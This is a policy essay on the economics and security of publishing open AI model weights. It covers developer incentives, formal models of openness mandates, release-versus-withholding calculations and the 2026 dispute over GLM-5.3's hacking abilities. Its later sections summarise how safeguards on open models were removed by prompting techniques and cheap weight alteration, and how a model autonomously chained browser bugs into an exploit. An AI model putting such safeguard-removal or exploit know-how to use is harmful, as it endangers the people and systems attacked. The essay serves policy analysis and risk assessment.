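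Amodei accepts that safety tests would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. In Anthropic's July statement, he says limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, since China has its own interest in preventing their use. He also expects chip controls to help indirectly, by making it harder to train very capable models outside the reach of American law. But China may be less willing to cooperate on tests with a country that is trying to hold back its AI industry.

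Europe has even less influence over the models that its people can download. The Centre for Future Generations therefore wants Europe to set release standards and also to prepare for misuse by monitoring AI incidents and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. The centre also suggests protecting the specialised data needed to fine-tune a model for a biological or infrastructure attack, because that data is often harder to get than the model.

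## Whether developers left alone choose the right degree of openness

Hands-off neutrality works well only if the releases that benefit developers are roughly the ones that benefit society. Developers consider their own revenue, costs and reputation, but publishing a model's weights also affects many people who never deal with them. Economists call these side effects externalities, and here some are beneficial and others harmful.

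Benefits that a developer cannot charge for leave it with too little reason to publish, while misuse that it doesn't pay for leaves it with too little reason to hold back. Let π be the change in the developer's own profit if it publishes a model instead of hosting it, b the benefit to everyone else, and h the harm to everyone else. A profit-seeking developer publishes if π is positive, but publication is good for society only if

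π + b − h > 0.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gains π, while other people gain b and suffer harm h, so the net gain to society is π + b − h. The developer considers only π. If π is −3, b is 10 and h is 2, it keeps the weights to itself and society misses a gain of 5. If π is 2, b is 10 and h is 20, it publishes and society loses 8. Nobody has measured b and h for a leading AI model, so it is unclear which mistake is more common. Hands-off neutrality does well if b and h are close to each other, or if π is usually so far from zero that they don't change whether publishing benefits society.

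### Why companies publish or hold back

Companies have private reasons for both forms of release, and a cloud company can profit from either. Hosting a closed model protects subscription revenue, keeps users dependent and supplies usage data. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a developer keeps these advantages even if withholding the weights delays no attackers. Publishing the weights can undercut a competitor's product, attract companies that make complementary products, or turn the developer's technology into a standard.

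*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) argues that the market makes models systematically too closed. In its theory, each firm excludes outsiders more than a planner who cared about everyone would. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that benefits to others grow as a firm becomes more open, while harms grow with usage and market share and shrink with spending on safety. Openness doesn't directly add to the harms, so the theory leaves out the extra danger from weights that anyone can strip of safeguards. It gives a reason to expect b to be large, but it can't show that b exceeds h.

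The evidence on what companies actually do is better. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compares major AI models with the best open model available when they came out. When a model led by 10 points on a 100-point benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Large technology companies were more likely to publish than other for-profit developers. Habibi explains this by the number of products a company can improve with its model. A small firm with few such products needs revenue from selling access now, while a larger one can gain more from improvements that outsiders make. A firm that owned nearly all possible applications would again have little reason to publish, because outsiders would add little to its own resources.

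The same study found that researchers working on language models became significantly more active after Meta released LLaMA. This is direct evidence that b is above zero, though it doesn't measure the value of the extra research. Habibi's theory also suggests a reason to distrust some calls for regulation. In it, a firm with a large enough lead may profit from making the open-source community less effective, because this slows its open rivals.

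Some of the benefit to outsiders eventually returns to the developer. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate returns to openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They infer that companies expect to earn the rest later by using what they learn from outsiders' work to improve their next model. To estimate this long-run value, they assume that the companies chose sensibly and calculate how large it must be to justify those choices. If the inference is roughly right, developers already count part of what would otherwise belong in b, and they publish more than a comparison of revenues alone would suggest.

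Contributions from outsiders also depend on who controls a project. Haese and Peukert examined 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that outside contributions rose after a new company joined and stayed higher over the following year. But a project's main sponsor can later change the terms. The company behind the search engine Elasticsearch did so in 2021, and the change split its community. Haese and Peukert also think some firms release code to deflect liability or avoid scrutiny. Such firms have a private reason to publish even if few people benefit.

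### A threshold, a penalty and the developer's response

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) work out how a developer would respond if a government penalised closed models because it thought developers published too little. They start from the EU's practice of exempting some open-source models from legal duties, which works much like a penalty on closed ones.

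The game has two firms. A "generalist" has already built a general-purpose AI model with performance α₀. A "specialist", which could be a company that makes legal software, wants to adapt it. The regulator first announces a threshold θ for what counts as open. The two firms bargain over how to share revenue, and the generalist then picks a degree of openness ω between 0 and 1. Values near 0 mean a closed service, and 1 means that everything is public and free of restrictions. Finally, the specialist fine-tunes the model and raises its performance to α₁. If ω is below θ, the generalist pays a penalty p. Its payoff is

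U = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p,

where the last term disappears if ω reaches the threshold.

Total revenue equals the final performance, α₁. The generalist bargains for a share δ of it, but collects less of that share the more open its model is. In exchange, openness improves its reputation at the rate ε. The generalist also pays to document and release the model, which costs more for a better model, and to host it, which costs less when users run it themselves. The specialist gets the remaining revenue. Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist but leaves it paying more of the hosting costs.

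Without regulation, better models tend to be more closed. A strong AI model can earn plenty from licences and subscriptions before anyone improves it, so opening it gives up a lot of revenue for little gain. A weak one may attract few customers until a specialist has worked on it, and partial openness makes that work affordable. Qiu and colleagues cite Google's mix of open and closed models as an example, and Habibi's figures show the same pattern across the industry.

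A generalist that would otherwise stay closed opens its model up to the threshold only if

p > θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

The right-hand side is what the generalist would lose by complying. Suppose α₀ is 2, α₁ is 10, δ is 0.8, and ε and c are both 0.1, and assume for simplicity that α₁ and δ don't depend on what the generalist does. With a threshold of 0.5, complying costs 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, so a penalty of 5 is enough to make the generalist open its model halfway. If the regulator then raises the threshold to 0.75, complying costs 6. The generalist closes the model and pays the penalty instead, so the stricter definition of "open" reduces openness.

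A rule that sets a minimum degree of openness can leave both the generalist, which releases the model, and the specialist, which adapts it, worse off without making the model more open. If the minimum and the penalty for missing it are both very high, the generalist may not release the model at all. For a strong model, a rule that does change the generalist's behaviour mostly shifts money from the generalist to the specialist, which also improves the model further.

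Weak models are the exception. In one example, with an initial performance of 0.1, an unregulated generalist stays almost fully closed, although both firms would earn more at a middle degree of openness, because it would have to pay for opening the model and expects only about half the revenue. A penalty changes the bargain so that the generalist gets a larger share, which makes opening worthwhile. This is an argument against hands-off neutrality, but it applies to weak models, and the political dispute is mostly about the strongest ones.

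### How a full-openness mandate can backfire

A government could also require full openness. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* studies this case with an established developer, a business customer that adapts the developer's AI model for its own users, and a cheaper rival that arrives in the second period. Openness lowers the customer's costs immediately. It also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later, because the customer can reuse published tools and configurations. The customer's growing experience with the first model discourages switching, since much of that experience would be useless with the rival's model.

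Let k be how strongly experience lowers the customer's cost of staying with the developer, Q₁ the effort the customer puts into adapting the model in the first period, and η₁ the model's openness. At the paper's second-period prices, the developer keeps the customer if kQ₁ ≥ η₁. The developer's best strategy changes as k rises.

| Value of experience with one model (k) | What an unregulated developer does | What a full-openness mandate does to welfare |
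| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | "Harvest": charges a high fee, opens fully and lets the customer leave | Nothing, because the model is already fully open |
| Medium | "Defend": charges a high fee and restricts openness to keep the customer | Raises it |
| High | "Dominate": charges a low fee and allows more openness, but not full openness | Raises or lowers it |

In the middle case, the developer restricts openness only to stop the customer from leaving, and the mandate removes the restriction without changing the fee. In the last case, the developer keeps its fee low so that the customer will use the model heavily and become attached to it. Under full openness, the developer cannot keep the customer, so it no longer has a reason to offer the low fee.

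The paper's formulas show how an openness mandate can reduce welfare. With the paper's illustrative values for the mandate and k at 0.26, an unregulated developer charges 0.5 and chooses an openness of 1.41 out of a maximum of 1.5. The mandate raises openness to 1.5, but the fee rises to 2.5 and the customer's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Welfare falls by about 13 units in that period, then rises by about 8 in the second, when the customer moves to a rival that has become easier to adapt. The overall loss of almost 5 units is a case of the "openness trap".

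If k is 0.25 instead, the same mandate raises welfare by almost 9 units. No regulator could measure the value of a customer's experience that precisely. The trap can also disappear if experience with one AI model is useful for the next. This seems likely for at least some of what companies learn, such as how to test an application.

Similarly, the paper finds that a small subsidy for the customer's use of AI can lead the developer to restrict openness and raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer ends up paying more.

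This theory is a poor guide to mandates for publishing weights. In it, a fully open developer can still charge a high fee for access, but in reality cloud companies that host permissively licensed weights could undercut that fee. The openness trap is therefore probably more relevant to rules that force developers to disclose documentation, tools and technical details.

### What both theories leave out

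The most serious omission in both theories is the harm that misuse does to third parties, such as fraud victims or a hospital whose computers stop working after an attack. Qiu and colleagues count only the two firms' payoffs and include safety only as part of the developer's cost of releasing a model, though they acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety risks. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* defines welfare as the profits of all the firms plus the gains to consumers, and notes that a full evaluation would add compliance costs and safety benefits.

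In terms of the earlier condition, both theories include π and part of b but set h to zero. Any welfare gain they predict from more openness therefore counts in favour of a mandate only if it exceeds the extra harm. The gain of almost 9 units in the example above would become a loss if full openness caused 10 units of damage to outsiders. The theories also leave out some benefits to people outside the deal, such as researchers who study a published model without buying anything.

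Both also take the quality of the original AI model as given, so they can show how a developer would release a model it already has, but not whether the prospect of open competition would have stopped it from building the model. The dispute between Dean Ball and Kristian Stout, discussed below, centres on that question.

### Bond yields after open and closed releases

If openness matters to people other than developers and their customers, investors might expect it to affect the whole economy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* looks for such expectations in US government bond yields. It covers 47 AI model releases (23 open and 24 closed) between late 2022 and 2025, and follows yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Many of the periods overlap, so the analysis uses a regression to separate the releases.

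Relative to their trend, yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p-values below 0.01). The rise after open releases is less certain, and some tests can't distinguish it from the trend. The difference was only about half as large for inflation-protected bonds, so changes in expected inflation may explain part of the result.

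Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many come from China. But neither a model's score nor its distance from the best model of the time explained the difference in yields, and Chinese open releases had much the same effect as other open ones. The result was weaker but still appeared when the analysis covered only five days on either side of a release.

It is much harder to say what investors were thinking. People have less reason to save for the distant future if they expect to be very rich or dead by then, and either belief would push long-term interest rates up. Higher yields after open releases could therefore mean that investors expect more growth from open models, or a greater risk of catastrophe. They could also mean that open models lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects. If the release dates coincided with other economic news, the models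 may not have caused the movements at all. The study is some evidence that openness affects the wider economy, but it doesn't show whether those effects are good.

### Where the $24.8 billion comes from

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models, a figure that is widely cited. They used data from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market for access to language models. Open models processed about 20% of the text on OpenRouter.

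For each week from June to August 2025, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that had a cheaper open alternative with a higher benchmark score. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for instance, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price. They then calculated what customers would have paid if everyone had switched to the better and cheaper model. The median saving was 70.6% of spending. Applied to an estimated market of $35.1 billion, this gives

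0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion.

Results range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other estimates of the market's size and ways of choosing the replacement model. They all depend on OpenRouter's customers resembling those in the rest of the market, which Nagle and Yue call a very strong assumption.

The $24.8 billion estimate covers open models that already existed but that customers weren't using, so it isn't evidence that developers publish too few models. If it shows a failure, the failure is the buyers', and more releases might not fix it. A second calculation in the same paper is more relevant to release decisions. Without open models, their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more per year for closed alternatives. That is far below $24.8 billion, though it probably understates what open models are worth, because it leaves out the knowledge that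 others gain from them and any pressure they put on the prices of closed models.

Customers may also have had good reasons to stay with closed models. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, mentions the cost of switching, trust in established companies, contractual guarantees and worries about Chinese developers. A bank that pays extra for a provider that accepts liability is buying something benchmarks don't measure. But Nagle thinks many engineers don't know about the latest open models, in which case part of the saving is real. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, as its chief economist.

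Even when customers really do save money, part of the saving is a transfer from closed developers. Society as a whole gains when the lower price lets people use AI for something they would otherwise have gone without, or when the cheaper model does the same job with less computing power.

Customers' habits have also changed since 2025. The investor Tunguz reported in June 2026 that open models accounted for 69.1% of identifiable usage on OpenRouter, so the estimate may already be out of date.

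### Does open release discourage investment?

CSET warned that losing revenue to open models could do lasting damage if closed developers respond by investing less in better models. Ball, whom Scientific American identifies as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made this argument the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a post that onusoz (2026) shared in full, he concluded that open weights "deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure on things like data centres). Ball also thinks that if open models dominate, the state might end up providing AI as a public service because private companies could no longer make money from it.

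Lambert, who generally supports open models, agrees with the first of these claims in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Strong open models reduce closed developers' profit margins, which leaves them less money to reinvest. Investors also expect those developers to be worth less in the long run, which makes new funding harder to raise.

Stout replies that a product can become a cheap commodity without investment stopping. Linux copied many functions of commercial operating systems, and Android and much of the cloud-computing industry were then built on it. Value moved from the operating system to applications, data and distribution. Stout also argues, against Ball, that free substitutes are no great threat if customers keep paying for the best models, and that if customers switch, they have decided the best models aren't worth the higher price, which is ordinary competition.

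The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because customers choose a model after someone has paid to develop it. Suppose a new model would cost 10 to develop and be worth 30 to its users. If open competitors need a year to catch up, the developer might earn 15 before then, so it builds the model. If they need three months, it might earn only 7, so it doesn't build the model, and society misses a net gain of 20. Customers can sensibly switch to a free substitute even if the original was worth developing. Ball can therefore consistently claim both that the best models are very valuable and that fast open competition makes them unprofitable.

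Open models have been catching up with closed ones faster. Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on a test of graduate-level science questions in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

Stout's Linux example is also less reassuring for AI, because a leading model needs one very large investment at the start. A company in another part of the industry would have to find it worthwhile to pay, perhaps a chip maker that wants to sell more hardware or, as in Habibi's theory, a company with many products to improve. This is possible, but nobody has shown that such companies would spend as much as the closed developers do now.

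So far, however, open models have not stopped investment. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion in capital spending on AI infrastructure for 2025, when open models were already only months behind closed ones. Investment might have been higher without them. Ball is probably right that open models reduce investment, but there is no good evidence that they reduce it by much.

It is also unclear whether slower investment would be bad for society. Lambert thinks it would be good on balance, because cheaper models would spread AI through the economy faster while the most powerful systems arrived later, leaving more time to solve the problems they bring. Someone who expects the next generation of models to cure diseases would see the delay as a serious loss. Whether the delay helps or harms society depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, and a company deciding whether to publish its weights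 has little reason to consider that danger.

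## Who gains when powerful weights are published

The harm from publishing a model depends on who gains abilities they could not otherwise get. A criminal who already has an equivalent model gains nothing from another one, but someone who has never had access may gain a lot. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls this added harm "marginal risk" and proposes a way to assess it.

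Who gains from publishing a model's weights depends on what publication is compared with. A policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) allows comparison with either closed models or older technologies. Suppose criminals commit 100 successful frauds a month with older tools, 140 once they can also use closed AI models, and 150 once someone publishes comparable weights. Publication adds 10 frauds a month if closed models are already available, but the total is 50 higher than with older tools alone. Supporters of release can quote the 10 and opponents the 50 while agreeing on the facts. The increase of 10 is the relevant figure for a government that is deciding about open release and expects closed models to stay.

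The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. The evidence on cyberattacks is now much better, at least on what AI models can do in tests.

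### How long each group has to wait

Withholding a model protects people mainly by delaying those who would misuse it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey works out what this delay is worth when it affects three groups differently.

If the weights aren't published, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for another way to get a capable model. They can steal the weights, train a copy on the hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic misusers won't go to that trouble, but more of them will act if a capable model is easy to get. Defenders, the many organisations and software maintainers who would use the model to protect systems, often have fewer options than the sophisticated adversaries because they have less money and can't steal or cheat.

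If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute after a random time T_S, and defenders after T_D. Commey gives each group a constant rate of success, λ_S or λ_D, so its chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long it has been looking. The average wait is 1/λ. In the baseline example, λ_S is 0.95 a year and λ_D is 0.70, so adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years.

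The rates of independent routes can be added together. Suppose, for illustration, that the adversaries' rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.25 from theft, 0.30 from distillation and 0.40 from foreign releases. If a government stopped distillation completely, the rate would fall to 0.65 and the average wait would rise to 1.54 years, longer than the defenders' wait. Better security at closed developers can therefore change who benefits from withholding.

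To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time that each spends with the capability while the developer withholds it, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ, the total for a group with rate λ is

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

At the baseline ρ of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. A higher λ always gives a higher A, so withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Commey calls the results elementary, but it still usefully corrects the claim that withholding always gives defenders more time. The result doesn't show that release is better, because withholding still makes adversaries wait about a year on average.

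A government may also want to know what release would add by a particular date. If a group gains q from the capability, the expected addition after t years is

q · e^(−λt),

which is the value of the capability multiplied by the chance that the group would still have no substitute. The table applies this after one year to the baseline and to two of Commey's boundary cases.

| Case | λ_S | λ_D | q_S | q_D | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
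| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Adversaries find substitutes slowly | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| The capability helps attackers far more | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the second row, adversaries have an 18% chance of finding a substitute within the year and defenders have a 78% chance, so release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. In the third row, adversaries have an 86% chance of finding a substitute. Release still adds more to them than to defenders, because in the remaining 14% of cases it gives them something five times as valuable.

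Opportunistic misusers hardly look for substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full value of the capability. The common argument that bad actors will get the technology anyway is therefore much weaker for a teenager who wants to attack a school's network than for a foreign intelligence service, where it may be right.

### When release does better than control

Faster substitution weakens the case for withholding, but it may not be enough to overturn it. Let V be the welfare from open release minus the welfare from keeping the model under the developer's control, and let V₀ be its value if sophisticated adversaries would never find a substitute. In the simplest version of Commey's calculation, where harm rises in proportion to capability,

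V = V₀ + (αq_S/ρ) · λ_S/(λ_S + ρ).

Here α is the annual harm from each unit of capability that adversaries gain. As λ_S rises, control prevents less of this harm, so V rises. If it crosses zero, it does so once, at

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = −ρV₀/(αq_S).

Suppose α is 1, V₀ is −2, and ρ and q_S have their baseline values of 0.35 and 1.10. Then θ is about 0.64 and λ* is about 0.61 a year, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 20 months on average. Otherwise control is better.

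There may be no such threshold. Faster substitution can add at most 1.10/0.35, or about 3.1, to V in this example. If V₀ were −4, perhaps because of widespread opportunistic misuse or a severe permanent loss, control would be better even if adversaries found a substitute immediately. A positive V₀ would make release better even if they never found one. People who agree on how quickly China will catch up can therefore still disagree about release if they assume different values of V₀.

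Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the weights would not limit that state, and release is better if its annual benefits, including better defence, minus the annual harm from added misuse, exceed ρ times any one-off loss. If ρ is 0.35 and the one-off loss is 10 units, the net benefit must be more than 3.5 units a year. So even when the most dangerous adversary gains nothing, the case for release depends on how much defenders gain and how many new misusers appear.

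### Four release policies compared

A fuller version of the calculation compares four policies, and in it harm can grow faster than the gap between adversaries and defenders. Commey calculates welfare first with one baseline set of inputs, then with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected defenders first, then publication with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
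| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The welfare figures include some background harm that occurs under every policy, so only the differences between them matter. The first two policies are close at the baseline, and both end with the weights public. Immediate publication with safeguards comes second at the baseline, which is a single set of values, but comes first most often across the wide range of combinations.

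All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, and Commey says the shares are not probabilities. The shares also depend on how widely the inputs vary. When Commey narrows the ranges, controlled access wins in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges it wins in 32.3%, almost as many as immediate publication with safeguards at 33.4%. Someone could make either policy look better by choosing different bounds, without any new evidence about AI.

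Assumptions about opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness affect the result more than the speed of adversary substitution, which gives the paper its title. Controlled access wins 2.5% of the time in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. That figure falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness increase, but only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters for adversary substitution.

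Two of these assumptions considerably favor open release. The first is that publication reaches defenders more than five times as widely as controlled access does, and the second is that its annual benefits are at least four times as large at the baseline. Commey varies the size of the benefits but keeps their order fixed, so more open policies never bring smaller benefits. That ordering is part of what people disagree about, though it may well be right. The comparison is most useful for deciding what to measure, above all how many opportunistic misusers a release would enable and how much protection new defenders would produce.

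### How far open models trail closed ones

The most common evidence on substitutes is the time that open models take to match closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, published its first public estimate for hacking in July 2026. Its American counterpart, CAISI, measured the gap in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and again in September for GLM-5.3. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026) made another estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated a more general one in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

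| Measured by | Open model | Capability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Longer simulated attacks | 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, combined measure | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Leading open models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | 3 months |

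Much of the variation comes from what each organisation measured. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on AISI's narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. A model that can find a single flaw may still fail at an operation with many steps. AISI calls its evidence on the longer attacks weaker because it covers only a handful of simulated networks. On one test of finding known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Z.ai's own figures in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

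The lag between open and closed models also depends on which models are compared. Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis to compare open models with the best publicly available closed ones. The lag behind models that laboratories have built but not released would be longer. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, so the lag also depends on where the open model comes from.

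The gap has narrowed on at least one consistent set of tests. AISI's internal evaluations put the lag at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months in mid-2026. A wait of four to seven months for an open model converts very roughly to a λ of 1.7 to 3 a year, well above Commey's baseline of 0.95 for adversaries.

The case for release is weaker than the calculation suggests, because defenders can download the same open model on the same day as adversaries. The calculation leaves out such shared events because it treats the two groups' waits as independent. If foreign open releases become the main substitute, λ_S and λ_D will move closer together, and adversaries' advantage from withholding will shrink. Government policy could widen the gap again, for instance if a ban on Chinese models slowed banks and hospitals but not criminals.

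Not everyone can immediately use a published model, either. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run Kimi K3, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A criminal group or a hospital can rent such hardware, but the criminal group may find it easier to ignore rules about where data can go. Running costs are a smaller obstacle. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at each developer's advertised prices. These estimates exclude the costs of staff, preparation and gaining access to a target.

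### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. In September, Anthropic staff published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of an open Z.ai model with similar abilities. They concluded that the model's release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but that defenders could benefit from the same capabilities.

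*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports results from two tests. In the first, each model tried to turn known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, a harder test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, although four successes in 100 is weak evidence of one.

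The hands-on trial is more worrying. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for bugs for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Epoch AI later got a similar result with GLM-5.3 and Firefox, so Anthropic probably did not exaggerate the model's ability in order to damage a competitor.

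In CAISI's tests, the same model looked weaker. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on the Chrome test, against 100% for the best American result, and 9.4% on another test, against 44.4%. Vonk explains that CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits in each attempt. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview, while CAISI used the best American score. GLM-5.3 can therefore be nearly as good as the model Anthropic withheld in April and still be clearly behind the best American models of September. The comparison with Mythos Preview is more useful for deciding whether to worry about attacks, because software that was vulnerable in April may still be running.

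Vonk points out that Anthropic profits if customers distrust cheap open models. He also notes that Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" but don't mention that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. The delay deserves credit, but the marginal risk depends on whether the safeguards worked afterwards.

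Supporters of open models make a more important objection: the predicted damage hasn't arrived. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls the podcaster Rob Wiblin saying it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got Mythos. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights of a comparable model, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if someone had leaked Mythos in April.

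Lambert reconsidered his claim at the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerabilities that included PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language most websites use. He still largely defended it but was "nervous about it", and admitted that "fine" was a poor word for a costly change in how people maintain software. He also stresses that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, works only if the attacker gets someone to visit a malicious page.

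The events of October are weak evidence against open models in particular. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reported that security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported successful attacks only on decoy servers. Lambert is probably right that the most dramatic warnings overstated what would happen in the first weeks.

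His claim about April is harder to accept. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the defenders with early access to Mythos had been working for more than four months. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A quiet September may partly reflect that work. A month or two is also a short time to judge, since victims may not notice an intrusion for months and nobody has usage records for downloaded models.

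In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe is alarmed by an earlier open model. He argues that attackers already use AI to write malicious software, and that fine-tuned open models could run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. Even so, he thinks the debate about keeping the best models away from attackers has gone on too long, presumably because good enough models are already public. His view of marginal risk differs from Anthropic's. If ordinary fraud needs only a modest model, restricting the next frontier model will do little to stop it.

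People also disagree about how much the harm should count. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, argued in a 2023 paper for caution about highly capable open models. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports her view that the clearest case for open models is that they keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Test results on hacking can't show how much weight that benefit deserves.

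### How well safeguards survive publication

Commey's calculation assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove any published safeguard, but that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. The GLM-5.3 results support the first assumption and cast doubt on the second.

Fasano and colleagues used three simple techniques to get GLM-5.3 to carry out simulated attacks between 64% and 100% of the time. The techniques failed against the hosted Claude models they tested. Two of the three weren't available to Claude customers, which is the advantage of hosting. Anthropic chose the tests and was assessing its own product, so the results may somewhat overstate Claude's advantage, but they fit what other researchers have found about open models since Llama 2.

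Altering the weights had the largest effect. The unmodified model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused between 2% and 12%, with no loss of accuracy on science questions. The computing cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200, either of which a criminal organisation could easily afford.

Other people posted modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. An opportunistic misuser who can download or rent a copy without safeguards doesn't need to know how to remove them. They still need to find that copy and get it running, so safeguards will stop some casual misuse, but perhaps much less than 62%.

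The result depends heavily on this number. If safeguards deterred only 30% of opportunistic misuse, with everything else at Commey's baseline, the annual loss from misuse would rise by 0.32 × 0.62 ≈ 0.20, which is a total loss of about 0.57 at a discount rate of 0.35. The welfare from immediate publication with safeguards would then fall from −1.112 to about −1.68, below the −1.459 for controlled access. The two policies produce equal welfare when safeguards deter about 42%. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it probably differs a lot between a model that runs on a laptop and one that needs a data centre.

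Limiting certain functions to trusted users has a similar weakness. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions of GLM-5.3 only to verified users. Verification works for a hosted service, but the weights Z.ai published were enough for Anthropic's researchers to produce working exploits, so the underlying ability was still publicly available.

Hosted safeguards also fail sometimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude for malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. The company could respond because it could see what each account was doing. These cases show that monitoring catches some misuse, but they don't show what share it catches. Commey assumes that controlled access prevents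 96% of the opportunistic misuse that unrestricted publication would allow, which may be too optimistic.

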